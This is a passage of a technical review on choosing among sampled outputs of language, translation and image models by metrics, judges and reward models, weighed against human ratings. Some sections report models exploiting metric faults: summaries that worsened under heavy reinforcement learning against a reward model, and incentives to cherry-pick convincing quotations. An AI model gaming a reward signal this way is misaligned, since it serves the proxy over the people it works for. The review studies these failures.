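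In practice, the candidates usually come from one model and are often very similar. Landesberg tested this case on 24 prompts, drawing four samples per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

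The overall and within-prompt correlations are closer when quality varies mostly within prompts. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 solutions each, 70% of the variance in correctness was within problems. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

A judge that chooses poorly among answers can still be good at comparing whole systems, because its errors on single answers partly cancel over thousands of prompts. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge's scores against a small set of labels, and the calibrated scores ordered pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time on average. Re-ranking makes a separate decision for each prompt, so errors on one prompt can't offset those on another.

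### Ties and pairwise judging

In Landesberg's main test, recovery was six points below the 27% that the normal model predicts. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties. For 99% of a sample of 500 prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score, so the program had to choose among them at random.

The number of possible scores seems to matter less than how the judge uses them. Landesberg simulated a judge with a fixed amount of error and varied only the number of score levels. Recovery was 57.6% with a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. GPT-5 used about 20 levels. That would have lowered recovery only slightly if it had spread similar answers across those levels, but it often gave similar answers the same score.

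One remedy is to show the judge two answers side by side and ask which is better. Landesberg compared this with separate scoring on 7,000 pairs, again using GPT-5. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where separate scores tied but the labels differed, pairwise judging almost always gave a decision, and 78.5% of these decisions were right. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many answers it had scored the same. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which inflated recovery for both methods.

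That test was best-of-2. With more candidates, a program has to combine the results of several comparisons. Comparing every pair of K candidates takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for K = 4 and 2,016 for K = 64. When Landesberg ranked four candidates per prompt using the comparisons already available, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts. However, almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

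When the judge did compare every pair, separate scoring worked better. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% for separate scores and 12.3% for pairwise judging. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% and 68.6%. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens with both models. The samples are small, and Landesberg doesn't explain why GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main test. Pairwise judging may still help with larger sets, but a good result for K = 2 doesn't establish that.

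### Random errors and blind spots

Some of a metric's error is random. A language model judge may grade the same answer 80 on one run and 85 on the next, and averaging several runs reduces that variation. On 500 prompts, Landesberg scored every candidate five times and averaged the scores, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the judge's mistakes remained.

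Other errors are systematic, meaning they are tied to some feature of the output and recur each time the metric scores it. For example, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge on ordinary answers and then applied it to a system instructed to be unhelpful. The calibrated scores averaged 0.31 higher than the labels, and rerunning the same judge would not have removed this error.

A metric has a blind spot when it systematically gives little or no penalty for a serious fault. As the rare-fault example showed, re-ranking can expose faults that ordinary testing misses. A pool of a hundred samples contains many more kinds of mistake than a model's usual output, and a metric that ignores one of them will pick a faulty candidate whenever the rest of its text scores high enough.

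Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used selection to look for errors that COMET misses. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations between English and German, used MBR to choose one, and compared the choices made with different similarity metrics. One translation chosen with COMET changed the year a musician left his band from 1970 to 1980. Another misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

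Amrhein and Sennrich then checked the numbers in about 2,000 chosen translations and reviewed the mismatches by hand to exclude harmless rewordings. In translations chosen with BLEU, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for chrF++ (a variant of chrF), 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. For personal names in English-to-German translation, COMET was clearly worse than both word-overlap metrics. From German to English, the 2020 version was about level with BLEU.

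One study measured how heavily COMET penalised different errors by changing one detail at a time in correct translations. With the 2020 version, changing a random noun lowered the MBR score by 0.232 on average, compared with 0.068 for a name and 0.037 for a number. By contrast, BLEU and chrF++ penalised changes to numbers and names more than changes to other nouns.

These penalties are small compared with the variation in score between good translations. Two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, while replacing one digit with another lowered the score by 0.024 from German to English and 0.011 from English to German. A translation with the wrong year could therefore easily outscore a correct one because of slightly different wording.

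MBR uses sampled translations as stand-in references, and errors in these might have hidden wrong numbers in the candidates. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by using two human translations instead. All the penalties grew, but those for numbers (0.068) and names (0.123) stayed far below the one for nouns (0.360).

They also retrained COMET on its original data plus about 61,000 translations in which they had altered numbers and names, and gave these translations lower scores. This reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. From English to German, translations chosen using the best retrained version still had less accurate numbers than those chosen using BLEU or chrF++. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in nearly the same way, which later training may not easily undo.

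These results come from two older versions of one metric, one language pair and a small translation model, so current metrics may not have the same weakness. But the method applies to any metric and can reveal other blind spots, such as translations that slip into another language.

### Length and style

A metric can also reward features that have little to do with quality. Reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not the responses are helpful, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). The paper also treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as sources of bias.

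Suppose a metric's score is the sum of quality and length, each measured in standard deviations, and the two are unrelated among the candidates for a prompt. Its within-prompt correlation with quality is then 0.71, about the same as GPT-5.2's in the table above. With K = 16, the chosen answer is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a random one and 1.25 standard deviations longer. The bias does no more harm than random error of the same size if readers don't mind the length, but if very long answers annoy them, quality can start to fall as K grows.

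Ordinary test sets can hide this bias because longer answers are often better. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore uses tests in which style and quality conflict. One contains pairs where the better response has the plainer style, and another uses Chatbot Arena comparisons where people did not prefer the longer or more heavily formatted response. A third covers seven features, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

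A metric can be biased towards longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for this with mathematics answers, which can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. An older reward model gave the padded answers higher scores, while state-of-the-art models could overcorrect and penalise them. A metric with either bias could re-rank a wrong answer above a correct one because of length alone.

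The evidence on length bias in language-model judges is mixed. Landesberg and Narayan report that judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality, and accounting for length helped them rank systems more accurately. But Landesberg found that length did not systematically bias GPT-5's errors. Adding length to the recalibration of the five judges raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points on average, mainly by breaking ties, but agreement with the labels about which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points. Developers need to test for length bias in the metric and on the task they plan to use, though human ratings are an imperfect standard for this because people have biases too.

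Removing one bias from a metric can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model to score well on a reward model, with a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter, but they also expressed too much confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. This experiment involved training, but re-ranking could have a similar effect, because a metric that no longer rewards length gives more weight to whatever else raises the score.

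Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. A correction has to be checked on the outputs that selection or training produces with it. They recommend doing this with at least two models and recording changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

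### Small margins at the top

The difference between the two highest scores may say little about which candidate is better. In the normal model, if two candidates' scores differ by $d$ standard deviations, the chance that the higher-scoring one is better is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\, d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho$ = 0.5, the chance is 52% for a difference of 0.1, 66% for a difference of 1 and 79% for a difference of 2.

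The top two scores also get closer together as K grows. On average they differ by 0.73 standard deviations for K = 4 and 0.38 for K = 64. With gaps of that size, the winner is better than the runner-up about 62% and 56% of the time, respectively. Selection still improves quality in this model, but with 64 candidates the runner-up is expected to be only 0.19 standard deviations worse than the winner.

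Landesberg found that using the margin between the top two scores to decide which prompts to send to a more expensive judge worked no better than choosing prompts at random. Larger margins went with slightly fewer mistakes, but those mistakes tended to be more serious. Since the top two scores were nearly always tied, the test is weak evidence about metrics with finer scales. Two other signs of uncertainty were more useful: the spread of five repeated scores, and the width of the range that the judge gave when asked for its uncertainty. Each correlated at about 0.26 with the quality that a perfect choice would have added.

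Schmidt and colleagues compared score margins with human verdicts. They paired the top-five results of two search systems for the same query, and three annotators graded the documents without knowing which system had returned them. When the new metric's scores for the two lists differed by less than 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, the higher-scoring list matched the human verdict 47.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When the scores differed by at least 0.20, it matched 96.8% of the time. With the standard search metric, which uses existing relevance labels, the higher-scoring list matched the verdict only 53.1% of the time, even when the scores differed by at least 0.20.

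The study compares search systems, not sampled answers, and Cohere, which funded it, sells two of the 14 systems tested. The 0.02 threshold is specific to that metric's scale, so it can't be applied to a reward model or COMET. To find a threshold for re-ranking, a developer would need human comparisons of candidates for the same prompt, grouped by the size of the score difference.

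## Human judgements of re-ranked summaries, answers and images

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers use them sparingly. In one of the experiments below, comparing two answers took about ten minutes. The experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and newer models outperform the ones they used, so the absolute ratings are mainly of historical interest. This section focuses on how the ratings changed when researchers used a metric to choose the output, and when they increased the number of candidates.

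### Summaries chosen by ROUGE and by reward models

Stiennon and colleagues tested the widest range of K, using summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled up to 2,048 candidates per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on summaries that users had written of their own posts. They selected among the candidates with four metrics: ROUGE, the two main reward models, and an earlier version of the smaller reward model trained on about three-quarters as much data. They measured quality by how often labellers preferred the selected summary to the user's own.

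With ROUGE, that share peaked at a smaller K and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and it fell much faster after the peak. ROUGE was the worst of the four metrics to select by, even though it was presumably computed against the user's own summary, which the reward models were not given.

Ordinary validation would not have predicted a peak. When labellers compared two summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time. In the normal model described earlier, an agreement rate of $a$ corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of

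$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi (a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big),$$

which is 0.22 for ROUGE. The true figure is probably higher, because labellers' own verdicts contain random error. With a correlation of 0.22, quality should keep rising with K and end up about 0.75 standard deviations above the average at K = 2,048. Instead it rose and then fell. The 57% describes typical pairs of summaries, and the few with the very highest ROUGE scores were evidently worse than it implies.

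ROUGE's agreement with labellers also fell as the summaries got better. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, it was about 50%, which is chance, while the reward models' agreement was still 62%. Using the supervised model's probability for a summary as the metric also did no better than chance on those pairs.

Part of the reward models' advantage comes from their training data. Labellers from the same project supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts, so the reward models had learned the preferences of the people who would judge their selections. The latest reward models were also trained partly on re-ranked summaries, including some that an earlier reward model had picked from 512 candidates. Labellers' verdicts on those summaries could correct some of the earlier model's errors before the test. A reward model trained only on ordinary samples might peak at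 a smaller K.

The reward models had faults that selection could exploit. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then tested whether the reward models scored the improved versions higher. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, about as often as human judges preferred it. When the edit made a summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Another test compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller reward model scored the repeated title higher in about 15% of pairs and the larger one in about 42%, even though the larger one did better on most of the other tests.

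The same project trained models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs earn higher rewards. Labellers found that light training against an earlier reward model improved the summaries. Further training made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' actual preferences. Re-ranking changed the outputs much less. Choosing from 2,048 candidates gives a KL divergence from the original model of about 6.6, whereas one of the heavily trained models had reached 250.

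Labellers judged summaries from a re-ranked system and a trained one to be about equally good when the two had the same average reward, even though the trained model had moved further from the original. The smaller divergence of re-ranking therefore did not make it safer at a given reward. With a realistic K, re-ranking has too few candidates to reach the rewards at which the trained models failed badly.

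### Answers that cite web pages

A question-answering system's candidate answers can differ in their sources as well as their wording, which gives a metric more differences to rank them by. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write a paragraph-length answer with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons selected among the candidate answers. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, researched and answered each question 64 separate times (K = 64).

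People preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, a comparison that isolates the effect of selection. In the paper's headline comparisons with human writing, judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to answers written by people using the same browsing tool 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. Those two figures also depend on the model's training and on the search engine.

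At K = 64, outputs chosen by a perfect metric would have won far more often than 68% of the time. In the normal model, a 68% win rate corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of about 0.28 if every verdict reflects true quality exactly. The judges agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so the reward model's correlation with true quality was probably higher than 0.28.

The measured benefit of re-ranking also depends on the baseline. Nakano and colleagues compared re-ranked answers with single answers sampled randomly at a setting they had tuned with human evaluations, which makes the comparison reasonably demanding. For summaries, Stiennon's team found that greedy decoding gave better results than random sampling. Re-ranking cannot use greedy decoding, because every candidate would be identical. If greedy outputs are better than the average sample, re-ranking needs a few candidates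 just to match them, so a comparison with one random sample overstates the benefit to someone who would otherwise decode greedily.

Nakano and colleagues also collected human preferences at smaller values of K, with the same 175-billion-parameter model. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted these preferences well up to K = 64. The researchers expected it to overestimate human preference at much larger K, because selection would eventually favour answers that both reward models wrongly scored highly. The paper's main comparison of three systems does not isolate the effect of K, because K increased with model size, from 4 for the smallest model to 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

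Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less than re-ranking did. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time, and combining reinforcement learning with re-ranking was little better than re-ranking alone. One explanation in the paper is that the reward model's training data came mainly from the original model and from re-ranked outputs, so it may have been more robust to re-ranking than to reinforcement learning. The 64 attempts used for re-ranking also visited many more websites than a single attempt could, and the reward model then compared what they had found.

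The instructions to judges limit what these percentages mean. Under the standard procedure, judges checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and did not have to research the facts themselves. This made verdicts more consistent, but it also rewards answers with convincing quotations, whether or not the quotations reflect the evidence fairly. Nakano and colleagues warn that this gives models an incentive to cherry-pick. For the comparison with Reddit answers, they instead removed the references from the model's answers and asked new judges to use a search engine to check any claims that weren't obvious to them.

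In a small case study of a single question, selection left a bias in place. The team sampled 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Of these, 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight included a remark that there is no standard wedding, but two of those remarks were about American weddings only. The reward model gave its highest score to an answer with one of those two remarks, so best-of-64 would have returned an answer with an assumed American setting even though the pool contained alternatives.

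### Support rises while plausibility falls

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had raters assess each answer on its own instead of choosing the better of two. Their system, GopherCite, uses DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, Gopher, to answer a question and quote a web page word for word as evidence. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to show that the answer was true. An answer counted as good only if a majority of raters found it both plausible and supported.

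The team tested two versions of the model: a supervised version trained on answers that raters had approved, and a version trained further with reinforcement learning. A smaller reward model, trained on 33,242 human comparisons, re-ranked the answers. The questions came from ELI5 and from Natural Questions, a collection of mostly factual questions with short answers.

| Questions | Version of the model | Approval of the first answer | Approval after re-ranking |
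|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Supervised | 50.4% | 80.0% (K = 64) |
| Natural Questions | Reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (K = 64) |
| ELI5 | Supervised | 36.4% | 57.9% (K = 64) |
| ELI5 | Reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (K = 16) |

On Natural Questions, re-ranking brought the supervised version close to the 83.5% that raters gave to the dataset's own answers and evidence. The samples are small, with 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5, and the 90% confidence intervals extend six to eight percentage points either side of each figure. The gains from re-ranking are well outside that range, but the difference between the two re-ranked versions on Natural Questions falls within it.

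Some of the gain from re-ranking came from using more web pages. GopherCite retrieves several search results and bases each candidate on one of them, going through the results in turn. A first answer can therefore quote from only one page, while re-ranking picks the highest-scoring answer across several pages. The benefit might be smaller if every candidate used the same page.

Menick and colleagues had raters judge several values of K and found diminishing returns. They reported K = 64 for Natural Questions and K = 16 for ELI5 because those values had worked best in this test. The table therefore reports the same ratings that were used to choose K, which introduces another winner's curse. If several values of K are about equally good, the highest measured approval among them is probably partly due to luck. To avoid this, a developer can choose K on one set of questions and measure approval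 on another.

On ELI5, raters found a smaller share of answers plausible as K grew, for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Combined approval was still highest at K = 16, well above its level for a single answer, so a rise in the share of supported answers must have outweighed the fall in plausibility up to that point. On Natural Questions, raters found about 90% of answers plausible, and the quality of the evidence was the main limit on approval.

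An answer can be well supported and still be a poor reply. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that confirmed it. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, because it explains nothing. If a reward model scores such answers highly for their evidence, a larger pool will contain more of them to select from. This would produce the pattern Menick and colleagues observed, but they do not show that it is why plausibility fell.

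Re-ranking added 30 percentage points to the supervised version on Natural Questions but only 14 to the version trained by reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. In the normal model, halving the spread in quality among the candidates would halve the gain. This explanation fits the ELI5 results less well, because re-ranking added about 21 points to both versions there, although the one trained by reinforcement learning used a smaller K. Menick and colleagues also suggest that the training used proportionally more ELI5 questions and so favoured that kind of answer.

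The reward model also helped the system decide when to reply "I don't know", which it did whenever the chosen answer's score fell below a fixed threshold. When the system attempted about 70% of the questions, approval of the attempted answers rose to over 90% on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5. Deciding when to abstain depends on comparing scores between questions, so even a reward model that is poor at ranking answers to the same question might do it well.

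Raters approved of many answers that were not true. Menick and colleagues tested the supervised version with K = 16 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their evidence approved of 59.3%. In a separate rating of the same answers, without the evidence but with lists of known correct and incorrect answers, 22.4% were judged true. Gopher itself, without quotations or re-ranking, scored 31.0% for truth, partly because it gave uninformative answers more often.

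When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation supports the answer in a sense, and raters accepted it, although their comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues point out that the format of answering with a quotation encourages this kind of error. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so there would be little to quote in support of a true answer.

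The study did not measure truthfulness both with and without re-ranking, so the TruthfulQA result cannot show whether selection made the answers less true. It does show that a human rating can itself be a proxy for truth. The reward model learned to predict whether people found an answer well supported, so even a perfect one would choose the Red Bull slogan over a true answer without a quotation.

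### Images chosen to match a prompt

Text-to-image models often get details of a prompt wrong, such as the number of objects or which of them is red. An obvious remedy is to generate several images and keep the one that best matches the prompt. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI-Bench*, tested this with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the openly available Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL). They generated nine images with each model for each of 800 prompts written by professional designers. Three annotators rated how well every image matched its prompt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly), giving 43,200 ratings.

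People rated every candidate, not just the ones a metric selected, so the team could compare any number of metrics without collecting new ratings. Stiennon's and Nakano's teams, by contrast, needed new human judgements for each combination of metric and K. Ratings of every candidate also show what perfect selection would have achieved.

The metrics score the match between image and text in different ways. CLIPScore converts the image and the prompt into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It handles relations between words poorly, and Li and colleagues compare it to a bag of words, which ignores word order. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are models trained further on human preferences between images. VQ² and Davidsonian Scene Graph break the prompt into simple questions and check the answers against the image. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model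 answers "yes" when asked whether the figure shows the full text of the prompt.

The table shows the average human rating of the chosen images. The last two columns show recovery, where choosing images by the human ratings themselves counts as perfect.

| Selection by | DALL-E 3, K = 3 | DALL-E 3, K = 9 | SD-XL, K = 3 | SD-XL, K = 9 | Recovery, DALL-E 3, K = 9 | Recovery, SD-XL, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
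| Random choice | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0% | 0% |
| CLIPScore | 4.05 | 4.01 | 3.34 | 3.37 | −3% | 11% |
| VQ² | 4.05 | 4.06 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 5% | 11% |
| HPSv2 | 4.07 | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 7% | 23% |
| ImageReward | 4.08 | 4.08 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 9% | 22% |
| PickScore | 4.09 | 4.09 | 3.42 | 3.47 | 10% | 26% |
| Davidsonian | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.34 | 3.39 | 16% | 14% |
| VQAScore | 4.16 | 4.25 | 3.43 | 3.56 | 38% | 40% |
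| Human ratings | 4.39 | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.95 | 100% | 100% |

VQAScore chose better images than the other metrics for both generators, and its lead grew with K. Its recovery was 36% at K = 3 for both generators and about the same at K = 9, as the normal model predicts for a metric whose accuracy does not change towards the top of its range. For DALL-E 3, PickScore's recovery fell from 17% to 10% and ImageReward's from 14% to 9%. The images these two metrics chose did not improve with six more candidates, although the larger pool contained clearly better ones.

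After re-ranking by CLIPScore, ratings rose slightly for SD-XL and fell by 0.02 for DALL-E 3, although the paper's text describes them as the same or lower. The fall for DALL-E 3 could easily be chance. Perfect selection from nine images gained 0.58 points, which implies that ratings of images for one prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.4. An average over 800 prompts then has a standard error of about 0.014. CLIPScore was close to useless for choosing among DALL-E 3 images, but the evidence that it picked worse ones is weak.

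Li and colleagues also describe VQAScore as two to three times as effective as the other metrics. The gains with nine images from DALL-E 3 fit that description (0.22 for VQAScore against 0.09 for the runner-up), but with SD-XL, VQAScore's gain was only about one and a half times that of PickScore (0.26 against 0.17).

The comparison favours VQAScore in one respect, because annotators rated only how well each image matched the text. PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on human preferences, which also reflect how attractive an image is, so these metrics will sometimes rank a more attractive image above the most accurate one. If annotators had been asked which image they liked best, the metrics might have ranked differently.

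Recovery is probably understated for every metric, because the winner's curse inflates the figures for selection by human ratings. The same ratings both pick the image and measure its quality, and three annotators per image are too few for their errors to average out completely. A new group of annotators would probably rate the chosen images somewhat below 4.61 and 3.95. VQAScore still falls short of perfect selection, but by less than the gap in the table.

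Better selection among SD-XL's images could not make up for its being a weaker generator than DALL-E 3. When people chose the best of nine SD-XL images, the average rating was 3.95, below the 4.03 for a single random image from DALL-E 3. When VQAScore was used to choose the SD-XL image, the average was 3.56.

Selecting images by VQAScore improved DALL-E 3's ratings more on difficult prompts than on simple ones. On prompts that required counting, comparison, negation or similar reasoning, it raised the average rating from 3.77 to 4.05 out of 5. On simpler prompts, a random image already averaged 4.51, and selection added 0.11. SD-XL had more room to improve on simple prompts, and its gains on the two kinds of prompt were almost equal.

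The results also confirm that a metric's correlation with human ratings over a whole dataset is a poor guide to how useful it is for selection. Across images from six generators, HPSv2 had the lowest correlation of three metrics, at 0.14, compared with 0.16 for CLIPScore and 0.29 for Davidsonian. Yet selecting with HPSv2 gained the most when choosing among nine SD-XL images, at 0.15 points, compared with 0.09 for Davidsonian and 0.07 for CLIPScore.

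VQ² is another case of a metric that did better in validation than in selection. Yarom, Bitton and colleagues proposed it in *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) for both evaluating and re-ranking images. The method extracts candidate answers from the prompt, generates a question for each one, and discards questions that can't be answered correctly from the prompt. A visual model then estimates the probability that each remaining answer is true of the image, and the score is the average of these probabilities. For the prompt "two girls are sitting on some grass", one question is what the girls are sitting on.

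Yarom and colleagues found that VQ² was the best of the metrics not specially trained for the task when tested on their collection of 31,855 image–text pairs. Many of those pairs were clearly mismatched. In some, a language model had rewritten a correct caption to contradict the image, for instance by changing a knife to a spoon. Choosing among nine images generated from the same prompt is harder, and VQ² did barely better than random choice at this for DALL-E 3. Some of the difference may also come from the visual models, since Yarom and colleagues ran VQ² with the 17-billion-parameter PaLI, while Li and colleagues ran it with the same open model as VQAScore.

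Li and colleagues examined cases where VQAScore disagreed with people and found three kinds of error. It miscounts when there are many objects, misses small details, and misreads ambiguous prompts, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. They present these errors as an instance of Goodhart's law. Average ratings were still rising at K = 9, so the errors had not yet outweighed the benefit of selection.

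### How much selection the tests applied

All four teams that reported human results collected judgements at more than one K, but several of their best-known figures come from a single value. WebGPT's comparisons with human writers and with Reddit used only K = 64 for the largest model, and GopherCite's test on TruthfulQA used only K = 16. These figures measure how good a particular system was at one K, so they can't be used to tell whether a smaller or larger K would have been better.

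The range of K also determines which faults a test can reveal. The last column shows this for the earlier example of a rare fault that the metric always ranks first. It gives the share of chosen outputs that would have the fault at each study's largest K if 1 candidate in 1,000 had it.

| Study | K judged by people | Average percentile of the winner at the largest K | KL divergence at the largest K (nats) | Chosen outputs with the fault |
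|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (images) | 3 and 9 | 90% | 1.3 | 0.9% |
| Nakano and colleagues (answers) | Several, up to 64 | 98.5% | 3.2 | 6% |
| Menick and colleagues (answers) | Several, up to 64 | 98.5% | 3.2 | 6% |
| Stiennon and colleagues (summaries) | Several, up to 2,048 | 99.95% | 6.6 | 87% |

With nine images per prompt, a fault of this kind would appear in about 7 of the 800 chosen images and would hardly affect the average rating. With 2,048 summaries to choose from, it would appear in most of the chosen summaries. The steady improvement from VQAScore between K = 3 and K = 9 is therefore good evidence that re-ranking helps with a handful of images per prompt, but much weaker evidence that it helps with hundreds.

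## Human judgements of re-ranked translations

Human evaluators have judged re-ranked translations much better than ordinary ones in some studies and worse in others. This may be partly because the studies use different baselines. Some compare re-ranking with a single random sample, while others compare it with greedy decoding or with beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds. As with summaries, greedy decoding and beam search are usually harder to beat than a random sample.

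### Early gains over beam search

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) introduced neural metrics into MBR decoding in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence for translation between English and German, and nine professional translators marked the errors under MQM. From English to German, the average penalty was 2.03 for beam search and 1.66 for MBR with BLEURT, a statistically significant improvement of about one minor error fewer in every three sentences. From German to English, the penalty fell from 0.35 to 0.27, but the difference was not statistically significant.

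The choice of metric mattered. From English to German, MBR on the same samples gave a penalty of 2.14 with chrF and 2.45 with YiSi, which compares words by neural representations of their meaning. Both penalties are worse than beam search's.

The translations chosen with BLEURT were more accurate as well as less awkward. Major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, major omissions from 18 to 7, and words that were wrong for the context from 151 to 98. But they shared fewer words with the reference, which lowered the BLEU score from 34.3 to 25.4, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the improvement.

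QE re-ranking of the same samples produced worse translations than beam search. On a scale from 0 to 6, professional translators gave beam search 4.47 and MBR with BLEURT 4.67. They gave QE re-ranking 4.05 with one version of COMET-QE and 3.44 with the next. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR avoids such candidates because they differ from the other samples, while QE re-ranking has no similar safeguard.

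In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes and colleagues also found that re-ranking with a single QE metric worked poorly. Annotators rated translations from 1 to 5. The large models were trained on more than 20 million sentence pairs and the small ones on about 200,000. Asterisks mark ratings significantly higher than those for beam search.

| Model and languages | Beam search | COMET-QE alone | Several QE metrics, tuned | MBR with COMET | Tuned shortlist, then MBR |
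|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, English–German | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 4.30 |
| Large, English–Russian | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.72* |
| Small, English–German | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90* | 3.79* | 3.83* |
| Small, English–French | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05* | 4.05* | 4.09* |

Re-ranking with COMET-QE alone never beat beam search in human judgements, although its choices had higher COMET scores in all four cases. Annotators who marked errors in the large English–Russian model's translations found 49 critical errors with beam search, 80 with COMET-QE and 45 with the tuned re-ranker, which combined four QE metrics with the model's own probability.

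The early gains therefore came from MBR with a well-chosen metric or from a combination of QE metrics. Neither study found that people preferred translations chosen with a single QE metric.

### One metric against several

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) repeated the comparison with a general-purpose language model and many more metrics. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produced 128 candidates per segment. Raters marked errors under MQM in 400 segments for each of six language pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Swahili and Hausa. The same rater judged every translation of a given segment, so a strict rater could not put one method at a disadvantage.

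The table shows average penalties across the six pairs, where lower is better. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats. MetricX is the reference-based counterpart of MetricX-QE.

| Translation | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| QE re-ranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
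| MetricX-QE shortlist, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Rank average over many metrics | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The same without word-overlap metrics | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| QE shortlist, then MBR with several metrics | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Neither MetricX nor MetricX-QE beat greedy decoding, and MetricX-QE was significantly worse. The team also tested other single metrics on some of the language pairs, for 24 combinations of metric and pair in all. The chosen translations had a higher penalty than the greedy ones in 18 combinations, significantly so in six, and a lower penalty in the other six, but never significantly. If selection made no difference, about one of the 24 tests would be significant by chance, and it would be equally likely to favour either method.

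Other neural metrics wrongly gave higher scores to the re-ranked translations than to those from greedy decoding. Averaged over 14 language pairs, translations chosen with MetricX-QE scored 84.4 on XCOMET-XXL (a larger relative of COMET), against 82.3 for greedy decoding, and 78.3 against 76.8 on the largest version of CometKiwi. This is a case of metric interference, in which evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection did not reveal the problem.

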